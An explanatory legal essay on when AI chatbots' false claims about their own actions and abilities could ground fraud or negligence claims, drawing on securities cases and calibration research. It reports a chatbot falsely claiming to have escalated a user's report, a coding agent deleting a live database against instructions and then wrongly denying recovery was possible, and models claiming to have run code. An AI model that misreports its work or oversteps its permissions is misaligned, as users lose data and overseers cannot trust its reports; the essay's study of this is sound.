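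A fraud claim is difficult here for the same reason it is with the chatbot's "I will remind you on Friday", because nobody at the company had any intention about the promise. When a person makes a promise, proof that they knew they could not keep it is strong evidence that they did not intend to, because a person cannot sensibly intend to do what they know they cannot do.

In California, a plaintiff who cannot prove that a false promise was fraudulent cannot sue for negligence instead. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a driver said that an insurer had promised to pay for repairs to her car and then refused. The state's Court of Appeal declined to recognise a claim for a negligent false promise. It reasoned that anyone who makes a promise without intending to keep it necessarily knows it is false, so a promise is either fraudulent or, for this purpose, innocent.

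Under this rule, Brooks could not sue in California for negligent misrepresentation over ChatGPT's statement "I will escalate this conversation," because it is a promise. *Tarmann* would not bar a claim over "Multiple critical flags have been submitted," which describes the past. Craddock's claim is likewise stronger if she relies on ChatGPT's assertion that the signature was binding than if she relies on its promise to be truthful. That assertion still has a weakness, because courts often treat a layperson's statement about the law as an opinion. Whether they would treat a statement by a chatbot sold partly as a drafting assistant the same way is an open question.

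### When a model denies an ability it has

A model's false denial of an ability can do as much harm as a false claim to have one. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. Lemkin reported on social media that the agent had deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced stronger separation between live and development databases.

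The denial did Lemkin little harm because he tested it, but another user might have rebuilt the records by hand or paid a consultant to recover them. A false denial is also less likely to be discovered than a false claim of ability, because a user who is told that data are lost may never try to recover them. If a chatbot wrongly says it can send email, the user soon finds out when the message doesn't arrive.

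Training a model to deny any ability it is unsure of would reduce false promises of the kind Brooks received, but it would produce more denials like the Replit agent's, and a denial can also mislead in the legal sense. Replit's agent denied a function that already existed, and Replit could have described that function correctly in the text it gave the agent.

### Four tests of materiality

American law defines materiality differently in different fields. The best-known definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which shareholders complained that two companies had left facts out of a document sent to them before a vote. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, there must be a substantial likelihood that disclosing the fact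 would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court feared that such a low standard would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia.

*TSC* governs disclosures to investors, so a court hearing a chatbot case would use it only by analogy. The omitted fact in Brooks's case is that ChatGPT could not contact OpenAI's staff. A reasonable person trying to report a dangerous fault would consider that important, because they would then look for another way to report it. The rest of the conversation did not include this fact. If the screen had shown, beside the answer, a notice that ChatGPT cannot report conversations and a link to a reporting form, the total mix would have been different and the false answer might have mattered much less.

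Some false statements, by contrast, are too trivial to be material. Suppose a user asks for a birthday limerick and the chatbot adds, "I tried three versions before settling on this one," although it wrote only one. The user can read the limerick and judge whether it is funny, so learning that there were no other versions would not significantly alter the total mix of information for a reasonable person deciding whether to put it in a card.

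*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) deals with events that might not happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold their shares after the denials sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected this fixed threshold and held that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude. A merger can be so important to a small company that even an uncertain one is material.

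For Brooks, the uncertain event was that somebody at OpenAI would read the conversation. Let *p* be the probability that this happens without any further effort from him, *q* the probability that an email of his own would lead to a review if nothing else did, and *V* the value he places on a review. Sending the email is then worth

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *V*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.5 and that without ChatGPT's assurance Brooks would have put *p* at 0.05. The email is then worth 0.475*V*. If he believes the assurance and raises *p* to 0.95, the email is worth only 0.025*V*, one-nineteenth as much. The figures are invented, but they show how falsely claiming to have reported a conversation can discourage the user from reporting it. *V* was large because Brooks wanted to protect other users as well as himself, so even a modest change in *p* could have altered his decision. In the limerick case, nothing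 important depends on the number of drafts, and the chatbot could change the user's estimate without changing anything they do.

Under section 538 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a matter is material to a fraud claim if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in choosing what to do in the transaction. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient considers it important, even though a reasonable person would not.

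ChatGPT's claims to Brooks satisfy the first alternative for the reasons already given. They probably satisfy the second as well, because he asked for a report several times and demanded proof, although a court would have to decide whether a company has reason to know what a user types into its chatbot. The second alternative could also cover the chatbot's claim to have tried three versions of the limerick. Suppose the user had written earlier that they never send a poem unless the writer has discarded at least two drafts. That preference is eccentric, but it would have been in the conversation when the chatbot made its claim. Chatbot users often volunteer preferences that advertisers rarely learn about individual customers, so a statement that would be trivial in an advertisement may be material in a conversation.

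The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception defines a material claim as one likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The agency presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, though a company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. ChatGPT told Brooks expressly that it had reported the conversation. That claim concerned safety and affected how he would use the product, so the agency could probably show it was material without relying on the presumption.

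"I tried three versions" is also an express claim, so on a literal reading the agency would presume that it is material. But the reason for the presumption applies poorly to a chatbot. The 1983 statement quotes the Supreme Court's observation that a business's willingness to promote something reflects a belief that consumers are interested in it. A company pays to print a sentence on a box because it expects the sentence to help sell the product, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to tell a user about three limericks.

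However, training may have some of the same effect as an advertiser's choice of claims. Brooks's lawyers quote OpenAI's acknowledgement that an April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained this way is more likely to produce whatever earns approval, and a user who asks for help will probably prefer "I have reported this" to "I cannot report this". If ratings favour such claims, those a model makes most often may well be ones that consumers care about, even though no employee selected them. A regulator would need evidence from the training data to show this for any particular claim, and a company could respond with evidence that a remark about drafts does not affect what users do.

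### How often models claim work they did not do

ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks belong to a wider pattern that researchers have tried to measure. In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another it gave a user a number it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error.

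Transluce used people and AI agents to search for such behaviour, so its results show that the behaviour exists and what it looks like, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. As a possible cause, the researchers pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and that the software discards those steps before the next turn. When a user asks how the model reached its previous answer, the model no longer has the information and makes up a plausible story. The same lack of information leads a model to say it has sent an email when the mail server rejected it.

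OpenAI began to publish rates in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied that model in August 2025. In one test, it asked questions about scientific charts but removed the charts. Answering anyway implies that the model has seen the missing chart. In another test, every call to the web-browsing tool returned an error, and in a third, the model received impossible coding tasks. OpenAI also used a second model to monitor the written reasoning behind answers to real ChatGPT users. In December, OpenAI repeated the tests for GPT-5.2 and its predecessor (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The figures below are for the versions that reason before answering.

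| Share of cases that OpenAI counted as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart missing from the question | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% with a flexible answer format, 89% with a strict one |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible or deceptive-prone coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first two columns come from the August report and the last two from the December one. OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, so comparisons within each report are safer, and small differences between the reports mean little. GPT-5 did far better than o3 on every test, after OpenAI had trained it on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when the chart was missing, although its rate in real traffic was about four-fifths lower.

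OpenAI traced part of the problem to instructions such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 prioritized following these instructions, which prevented it from explaining that the chart was missing. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by about 20 percentage points when the instructions were lenient. OpenAI judged some coding failures arguably benign. When the task did not match the code supplied, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch instead of falsely claiming success.

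Deployers routinely write instructions of this kind. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with deliberately broken tools, using the default prompt of a common agent framework. The researchers found nothing in the prompt that encouraged deception, but it contained the line "Don't give up! You're in charge of solving the task". They regarded this as standard practice. A deployer that demands an answer in every case and gives the model no way to report a failure has helped produce any false claim that follows. A court looking for carelessness could reasonably examine the prompt as well as the model.

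OpenAI's definition of deception covers more than false claims about actions. It includes any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it did, such as one that invents citations or expresses more confidence than the reasoning supports. It also includes claims to be working in the background when no work is going on, which is close to what happened to Brooks. The monitor therefore found false claims of action in at most 1.6% of real traffic, though it may have missed some.

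Results from 2026 do not show steady improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5, released in April, had higher rates of deception than GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others. OpenAI also used both models to replay its staff's coding sessions, and GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that test was low in severity, and both models reached the second-highest severity level in only 0.01% of cases.

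A rate of this kind is relevant to what the company knew. It cannot settle whether a statement is material, because that depends on what the statement meant to the person who received it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after finding that it usually answered questions about a missing chart, so the company could not easily claim that such answers were unforeseeable. It could point to the low rate in real traffic, and to the fall from GPT-5.1, as evidence of reasonable care. That average would be less persuasive in a case like Brooks's. His conversation lasted 300 hours, and according to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations.

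## Omnicare: honest opinions that turn out to be wrong

OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT had sent Allan Brooks's report, but a model's prediction that it will do a task well is harder to call false. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant tells a shop owner, "I believe I can do this reliably," and then gets the accounts wrong. The failure does not prove that the statement was false when the assistant made it. U.S. courts have faced a similar problem with documents that companies write for investors. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), which concerned a company that said it believed it was obeying the law.

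### Two sentences about obeying the law

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must usually first file a registration statement, which describes the company and the shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if this document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

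Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with federal and state law. It also said it believed its contracts with manufacturers were "legally and economically valid arrangements". Near these statements, it disclosed that some states had taken action against manufacturers for paying pharmacies, and that the federal government had concerns about manufacturers' rebates.

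The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11. They argued that Omnicare's two statements were untrue because the company had been breaking the law, and they expressly said they were not alleging fraud.

A trial judge dismissed the case because the funds had not claimed that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit revived it, ruling that the funds only had to allege that the opinion was "objectively false", even if everyone at Omnicare had believed it.

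The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Sixth Circuit's rule because the rule treated opinions as facts. Saying "I think the coffee is hot" does not express the certainty of "the coffee is hot." The Court also gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has released a sharper one, her statement is false, even if she doesn't know about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is true, because she does believe it and her words allow for the possibility that she is wrong.

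### When an opinion can still create liability

Omnicare wanted the Court to go further and hold that a sincere opinion can never mislead. The Court refused, and described three ways a company can be liable for an opinion.

- **The speaker does not hold the opinion.** "I believe our televisions have the highest resolution" is a false statement about the chief executive's own mind if she knows they are second best.
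- **The opinion contains a false statement of fact.** If she adds that the reason is a patented technology that competitors cannot use, she is liable if the company has no such technology, however sincere she is.
- **The speaker leaves out facts about the basis of the opinion.** A reasonable investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" would probably expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence could mislead even though the directors believe it.

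Liability for stating an opinion without a basis depends on what basis a reasonable reader would assume it had. The Court pointed out that people infer more from a specific opinion than from a vague one. If a chief executive says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse, readers will suppose that somebody counted them. They will infer less if she says only that she believes the company has enough stock to meet demand.

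A company does not have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion. The Court imagined six senior lawyers approving a practice and one junior lawyer doubting it. The company could say it believed the practice was legal without mentioning the junior lawyer's doubts, and the statement would not be misleading even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. The pension funds also alleged that a lawyer had warned Omnicare that one contract carried "a heightened risk" of breaking the kickback laws. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider that allegation, along with the lawyer's expertise and Omnicare's own warnings to investors.

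Justice Scalia agreed that the Sixth Circuit was wrong but objected to the majority's rule about omitted facts concerning an opinion's basis. He argued that a person who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough, so an expert's opinion implies only that the expert considers its basis sufficient, not that a reasonable listener would. He expected that whenever an opinion turned out wrong, investors would argue that the company should have investigated more.

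### A 90% forecast that failed

The next year, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied these rules to a numerical forecast in *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi* (2016), often called *Tongue v. Sanofi*. In 2011 the drug company Sanofi bought Genzyme, which was developing the multiple sclerosis treatment Lemtrada. As part of the price, Genzyme's shareholders received a tradable right that would pay $1 if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lemtrada by 31 March 2014, and more if the drug sold well. The offering documents gave a 90% probability of approval by that date.

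They did not mention that FDA officials had repeatedly criticised the design of the trials. Patients knew which drug they were taking, and this can bias the results. When the FDA published its reviewers' objections in November 2013, the price of the right fell from $2.00 to $0.77. The agency rejected the drug in December and approved it the following November, too late for the payment.

The Second Circuit held that the forecast was not misleading, mainly because the FDA's criticism did not conflict with it. FDA officials had said they might accept the trials if the drug showed an "extremely large effect", and nobody disputed that the effect was large. The investors were sophisticated, the FDA had published its preference for trials in which neither patients nor researchers know who receives which drug, and Genzyme had disclosed that its own trials were not designed that way. The court accepted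 that the investors would have liked to know about the criticism and might have acted differently, but it held that omitting a fact of interest to investors does not by itself make an opinion misleading.

The rejection alone could not have shown that 90% was a bad estimate, since a drug with a 90% chance of approval is still rejected one time in ten. A company that forecasts one drug's approval has only one result to compare with its forecast, whereas a company whose chatbot tells thousands of users that it will succeed can count how often it does.

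### Implying more confidence than the speaker has

*Omnicare* interprets one securities statute, but the common law of fraud contains a similar idea. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as stated, lacks the stated or implied confidence in the statement, or knows that they lack the stated or implied basis for it.

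A Nebraska case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* gives an everyday example of such a statement. In 1984 Don Nielsen was thinking of buying a house from Orlene Adams. She told him about some moisture at the foot of the basement stairs, and he asked whether there had been water problems anywhere else in the basement. "Absolutely not," she said. He bought the house, and about a month after he took possession, spring rain flooded the basement. He removed the panelling and found rotten studs. Adams admitted that she had concealed an earlier leak, but said she had thought it was fixed.

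The jury found for Adams, and Nebraska's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge's instructions had treated an intent to deceive as a separate requirement. The court quoted a leading textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, which says that a person who asserts something so positively as to imply knowledge, while aware that they do not know, deceives the listener about "the extent of his information". If Adams had never had a leak but had also never looked behind the panelling, "Absolutely not" would still have implied knowledge she didn't have.

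An honest belief is a defence to fraud even if it is unreasonable. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company incorrectly told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed this, even though they had no reasonable grounds for the belief.

Section 526 comes close to a legal rule about calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Let *s* be the confidence that a speaker expresses, *b* the confidence that the speaker really has, and *r* the rate at which such statements prove right. The total overstatement has two parts:

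*s* − *r* = (*s* − *b*) + (*b* − *r*).

Suppose a company tells customers that its software will succeed 90% of the time, its engineers privately expect 75%, and the true rate is 60%. Of the 30 points of overstatement, 15 are insincere, because the company claimed more confidence than it had. The other 15 are the engineers' mistake. Under section 526, the insincere part is fraudulent, but the mistake is fraudulent only if the company also knew it lacked the basis it implied for its claim. Otherwise, the mistake is a matter for negligence law and statutes such as section 11.

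The legal rule is narrower than calibration. A court judges what one speaker told one listener, whereas calibration is measured across many statements. Calibration also counts underconfidence as an error, but section 526 does not make it fraudulent to express less confidence than one has. A user may still lose money by abandoning a job the assistant could have done, as Jason Lemkin might have if he had believed Replit's agent about the rollback.

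### "I believe I can do this reliably"

The *Omnicare* rules apply most easily to the bookkeeping assistant if it gives a false reason for its confidence. If it says, "I believe I can do this reliably because I check every payment against your bank's records," and the product has no connection to the bank, that reason is a false statement of fact, even though the sentence begins with "I believe."

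When the assistant gives no reason for its confidence, a court would have to ask what a reasonable user would assume that confidence is based on. Few shop owners know how developers test models, but they might well assume that somebody had tried the product on bookkeeping, and they would certainly not expect the company's own results to show that it often fails. The U.S. Supreme Court said that an investor expects an opinion to be one that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession". The assistant's wording also matters. A user has much more reason to think somebody measured its accuracy if it says "I match about 98% of payments correctly" than if it says "I should be able to help with that".

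If developers weren't liable for stated opinions that lacked a reasonable basis, a developer could protect itself by training its model to begin every claim with "I believe". The Court had the same worry about companies, and observed that "those magic words can preface nearly any conclusion".

The remaining possibility is that the assistant does not hold the belief it expresses. In *Omnicare* it was clear, in principle, whose belief was being expressed, because "we" meant a company whose officers had beliefs about its contracts. It is much less clear whose belief a model expresses when it says "I believe".

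### Whose belief counts

One answer is that the statement expresses nobody's belief. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that current AI systems can "neither lie nor con", because a liar must know the truth and deliberately depart from it. He concludes that people should bring their claims against the companies that operate the systems, which do have interests and may know the truth.

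It makes more sense to read a model's "I believe I can do this" as a conventional way of expressing confidence, and to ask whether that confidence was justified, than to read it literally. If Rehak is right that models have no beliefs, a literal reading would make the sentence false every time, even when it gives users an accurate idea of what to expect. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar result in *Omnicare*. The chief executive who thinks she is lying about her televisions is not liable if they really do have the highest resolution, because a statement that happens to be right is unlikely to harm anyone.

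Rehak's premise is also open to dispute. He argues that lying would require at least an internal state, motivation and a model of other minds. A language model has internal states in the engineering sense, since the numbers it computes change with its input and affect its answer. People disagree about whether any of these states are beliefs.

Researchers can avoid that disagreement by defining a model's belief as something they can measure. The Singapore Consensus (2025), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, takes this approach. For example, researchers could ask a model many times, in neutral wording, how likely it is to complete a set of accounts correctly, and treat the average answer as its belief. If the average is 60% and the model tells customers that it is confident, it overstates its confidence by this measure, and nobody has to decide whether it has a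 mind.

Different measurements of a model's belief can give different answers. A model might give 60% when researchers ask about accounts in general and 90% when a customer asks about theirs, and researchers would then have to justify treating one figure as the belief and the other as a departure from it. The model may also be sincere and wrong, since Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested overestimated its own success. Because a model is not a legal person, a gap between its measured belief and its words would not by itself prove that any person or company had the state of mind that fraud requires, but it would be evidence of a fault that the developer could have found.

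A court would most naturally examine the developer's belief. Nobody at the company has a belief about the sentence the assistant wrote for this shop owner, but its engineers may well have a belief about how often the assistant gets accounts right. If they think it often fails and know that it tells customers otherwise, the company is in nearly the same position as the chief executive who knows her televisions are second best. A deployer that bought the model may have no such belief, because it may never have seen the developer's test results.

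Objective standards remove the need to look for a belief. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by such standards because they have no intentions, and should hold the people and companies that use them responsible for the risks. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also draws on the law of agency, but warns that monitoring and incentives, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may work poorly on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If a company cannot supervise each answer, it can take care mainly beforehand, by testing the system and deciding what to let it say.

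To decide whether an opinion had an adequate basis, the majority in *Omnicare* asked what a reasonable reader would expect, not what the company thought. Courts could apply that objective standard to a model without deciding whether it believes anything. Justice Scalia's test would be much harder to apply because it depends on whether the speaker considered the basis sufficient, and a chatbot may tell a user that it is confident when no one has considered that question.

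### When the developer's tests show 60% success

Suppose the company that developed the bookkeeping assistant also sells it. Before launch, the company tested it on 200 sets of accounts, and it reconciled 120 (60%) correctly. A shop owner asks the assistant whether it can reconcile the month's accounts for a tax return. The assistant replies, "Yes, I'm confident I can do this reliably." The accounts come out wrong, and the shop owner pays a penalty. Assume a court treats the reply as the company's own statement.

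The difference between 60% and "reliably" can change what a reasonable person does. Suppose a human bookkeeper charges £100 and a mistake leads to a £500 penalty. If the assistant succeeds 95% of the time, its expected cost is 0.05 × £500 = £25, so it is the better choice. If it succeeds 60% of the time, its expected cost is 0.40 × £500 = £200, and the shop owner should pay the bookkeeper instead.

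The shop owner's strongest argument is that the assistant left out a fact about the basis for its confidence. The company had measured what the assistant expressed confidence about, and the result contradicted it. That makes the test result different from the junior lawyer's doubts, which six better-qualified opinions outweighed, and from the FDA's criticism of Lemtrada, which was compatible with a 90% chance of approval. If the assistant had a 90% success rate on such accounts, the chance of 120 or fewer successes in 200 attempts would be far less than one in a billion.

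The company's best reply is that the overall success rate does not describe this customer's task. Suppose 100 of the 200 test accounts were short, with fewer than 50 transactions, and the assistant completed 95 of them correctly. The other 100 were long, and it completed only 25 correctly. The average is still 60%, but there were good grounds for a confident statement if the shop owner had 30 transactions, and very poor grounds if the shop owner had 300. A court would need to see the results for accounts like the shop owner's and know whether the company had changed the model since the tests.

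To prove fraud, the shop owner would need to show, besides the 60% result, that somebody at the company knew the assistant was telling customers it was reliable, or consciously ignored a serious risk that it was. Conversation logs or complaints could prove this. Without such evidence, it would remain possible that the company knew how often the assistant failed but not what it said about itself. Negligence would be easier to prove, because a company that measures a 40% failure rate should check whether its product claims to be reliable.

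The company could easily have avoided the problem. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis of an opinion or by making clear "the real tentativeness of its belief". Justice Scalia doubted that any ordinary phrase would satisfy the majority and asked whether a speaker would have to say "In my highly tentative estimation?" If a company has test results, having the assistant report them is better than adding more cautious words. The assistant can say that it completed about a quarter of long accounts correctly in the company's tests.

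### When nobody ran any tests

Suppose instead that the company never tested the assistant on bookkeeping. The company then has no result that contradicts the assistant's confidence, and nobody there privately believes that the success rate is 60%. The shop owner would have to argue that the omitted fact is that the company did no testing.

This resembles the *Omnicare* example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. The argument depends on whether a reasonable user would assume somebody had tested the assistant. That assumption is reasonable for a product sold as a bookkeeping assistant, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users know its developer cannot have tried every task. Formal tests may not be the only acceptable basis for such a statement. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a company might sometimes rely on advice from regulators or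 consistent industry practice instead of consulting a lawyer. A deployer might similarly rely on the developer's results for comparable accounts.

Fraud is harder to prove if the company never tested the model's claims. The company can compare itself to the directors in *Derry v. Peek*, who had no good grounds for what they said but honestly believed it. That defence still requires an honest belief, and a company that never considered whether the claims were true may not have had one.

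The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits of ignorance as a defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Whistleblowers accused pharmacies of overcharging public health programmes by reporting their full retail prices as their usual ones, although they offered many customers discounts. The case concerned the False Claims Act, a statute against defrauding the government, but the Court said that the Act's definition of knowledge largely follows the common law of fraud. According to the ALI Adviser, the Court cited section 526 and the equivalent section of the newer Restatement (Third).

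The U.S. Supreme Court held that what matters is what the company itself believed at the time, not what a reasonable company might have believed. A company is also at fault if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids finding out. A developer that overlooked bookkeeping would probably not meet that description. The description would fit much better if an engineer had warned that the assistant seemed to fail on long accounts, and a manager had refused to test it because bad results would be awkward to have on file.

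If the law punished only known falsehoods, developers would have a reason not to test their models, since no one could show that a company without test results had contradicted them. Making companies liable for statements that lack a basis reduces that incentive, because the lack of testing can itself make a statement misleading. Negligence law has a similar effect, since a company that never tested its product will struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds for what the product told customers.

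### A chat is not a securities filing

The analogy with *Omnicare* is weakest on what readers expect. Lawyers and executives prepare a registration statement over weeks, and the law requires the company to file it. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this when it said that investors do not expect such a document to contain the "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" of daily life. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* likewise notes that an opinion in a registration statement carries more weight than one in a blog. A chatbot answers in seconds and in a conversational tone, so a company could argue that "I'm confident" is closer to a friend's encouragement than to a statement in a prospectus.

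The wording of a chatbot's answer is also less deliberate. An investor can reasonably assume somebody chose "we believe" over a plain assertion. A model may say "I can" to one user and "I believe I can" to the next about the same task. If a court gave that difference great weight, chance would decide which users had a claim.

Section 11 is also unusually strict, because a company can be liable for an innocent misstatement. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* treats the *Omnicare* standard as difficult to apply even to other securities claims, namely those under section 10 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which require scienter. A chatbot user who sued for fraud or negligence would have to prove the fault required for that claim, as well as that the opinion was misleading.

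The idea of an implied basis is much older than section 11. The U.S. Supreme Court traced it partly to an 1884 English case, *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp.*, in which the seller of a hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" although the tenant was behind on the rent. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. A developer usually knows far more than a shop owner about how often its model fails, so this reasoning applies to statements in a chat window as well as to those in a prospectus.

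Chatbot users may also deserve more protection than investors, because most people who ask a chatbot whether it can do their accounts are laypeople. In *Sanofi*, the Second Circuit acknowledged that a layperson might have taken the company's optimism as an assurance of success, but held that sophisticated investors could not claim to have done so.

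## Tests of whether models can predict their own success

Hundreds of attempts can show whether a bookkeeping assistant was wrong to call itself reliable, though one failed set of accounts cannot. A researcher asks a model how likely it is to complete each task, lets it try them all, and compares the forecasts with the results. Barkan and colleagues did this in three experiments on programming, a convenient subject because automated tests can check whether a program works. The method of scoring the forecasts matters, because two equally overconfident models can differ greatly in how useful their forecasts are.

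### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model attempts *N* tasks. Before task *i* it states a probability of success *pᵢ*, and the result *yᵢ* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of tasks it completes:

overconfidence = (1/*N*) Σ *pᵢ* − (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*.

A model can score zero on this measure and still mislead people, if it overestimates its chances on hard tasks and underestimates them on easy ones. To catch this, researchers sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compare forecast with success inside each group. If group *g* contains *n_g* tasks, then

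calibration error = Σ (*n_g*/*N*) × |average forecast in *g* − success rate in *g*|.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and result:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Discrimination is usually measured separately with AUROC, the probability that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that halved all its percentages would keep the same score.

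Suppose two bookkeeping assistants each attempt 100 sets of accounts and get 60 right. Before every set, Assistant A estimates its chance of success at 90%. Assistant B's estimate is 96% before each of the 60 it gets right and 81% before each of the 40 it gets wrong, which also averages 90%.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 30 points |
| Calibration error | 0.30 | 0.35 |
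| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.24 | 0 |

B has the larger calibration error because it gives an 81% chance of success to tasks that always fail. But B's forecasts are much more useful to a user who has seen both records, because the user can read 96% as success and 81% as failure. The user can also learn to read A's 90% as 60%, which is correct on average but is the same for every set of accounts.

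This difference affects how much users pay. At the earlier prices, a human bookkeeper charges £100 per job and a mistake costs £500. Taken at face value, the forecasts always make both assistants look cheaper than the bookkeeper, since even an 81% chance of success implies an expected penalty of only £95. A user who believes either assistant on all 100 jobs pays for 40 mistakes, or £20,000. A user who corrects A's forecast to the actual 60% success rate hires the bookkeeper for every job, because the bookkeeper is cheaper at that rate, and pays £10,000. A user who corrects B's forecasts hires the bookkeeper only for the 40 jobs marked 81% and pays £4,000.

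Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Correcting their predictions requires a record of past results, which a company can collect much more easily than a customer. The correction may fail if the company updates the model or if the customer's tasks differ in kind from those in the record.

### Forecasts for single tasks

For their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a public set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in one attempt. They also warned the model that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. Separately, they had the model write the program.

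The models came from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude), and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the models can reason privately before they answer. The researchers switched this off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving a percentage, which would then not have been a forecast.

All the models predicted that they would complete more tasks than they did. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was a partial exception. Its overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and it seemed to be getting better at making this distinction, though most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

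The experiment did not compare the models with people, who can also be overconfident. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and others in which language models judged their own answers to trivia and drawing-interpretation questions about as well as people did, or better.

These models are now about a year old or older, but the pattern has continued. *Blind Spots* (2026), published in October, asked models to forecast their success before they began tasks on a computer's command line. The least overconfident, the large Chinese model GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

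### When a wrong forecast costs money

A forecast matters most when it leads someone to accept or refuse a job. Barkan and colleagues tested models' forecasts in this setting by offering each model nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and said whether it accepted. It earned $1 for an accepted contract if the program worked and lost $1 if it did not. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

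The researchers ran 512 such series per model and chose the tasks so that the model could do exactly half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as one that refused them all. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept only the half it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

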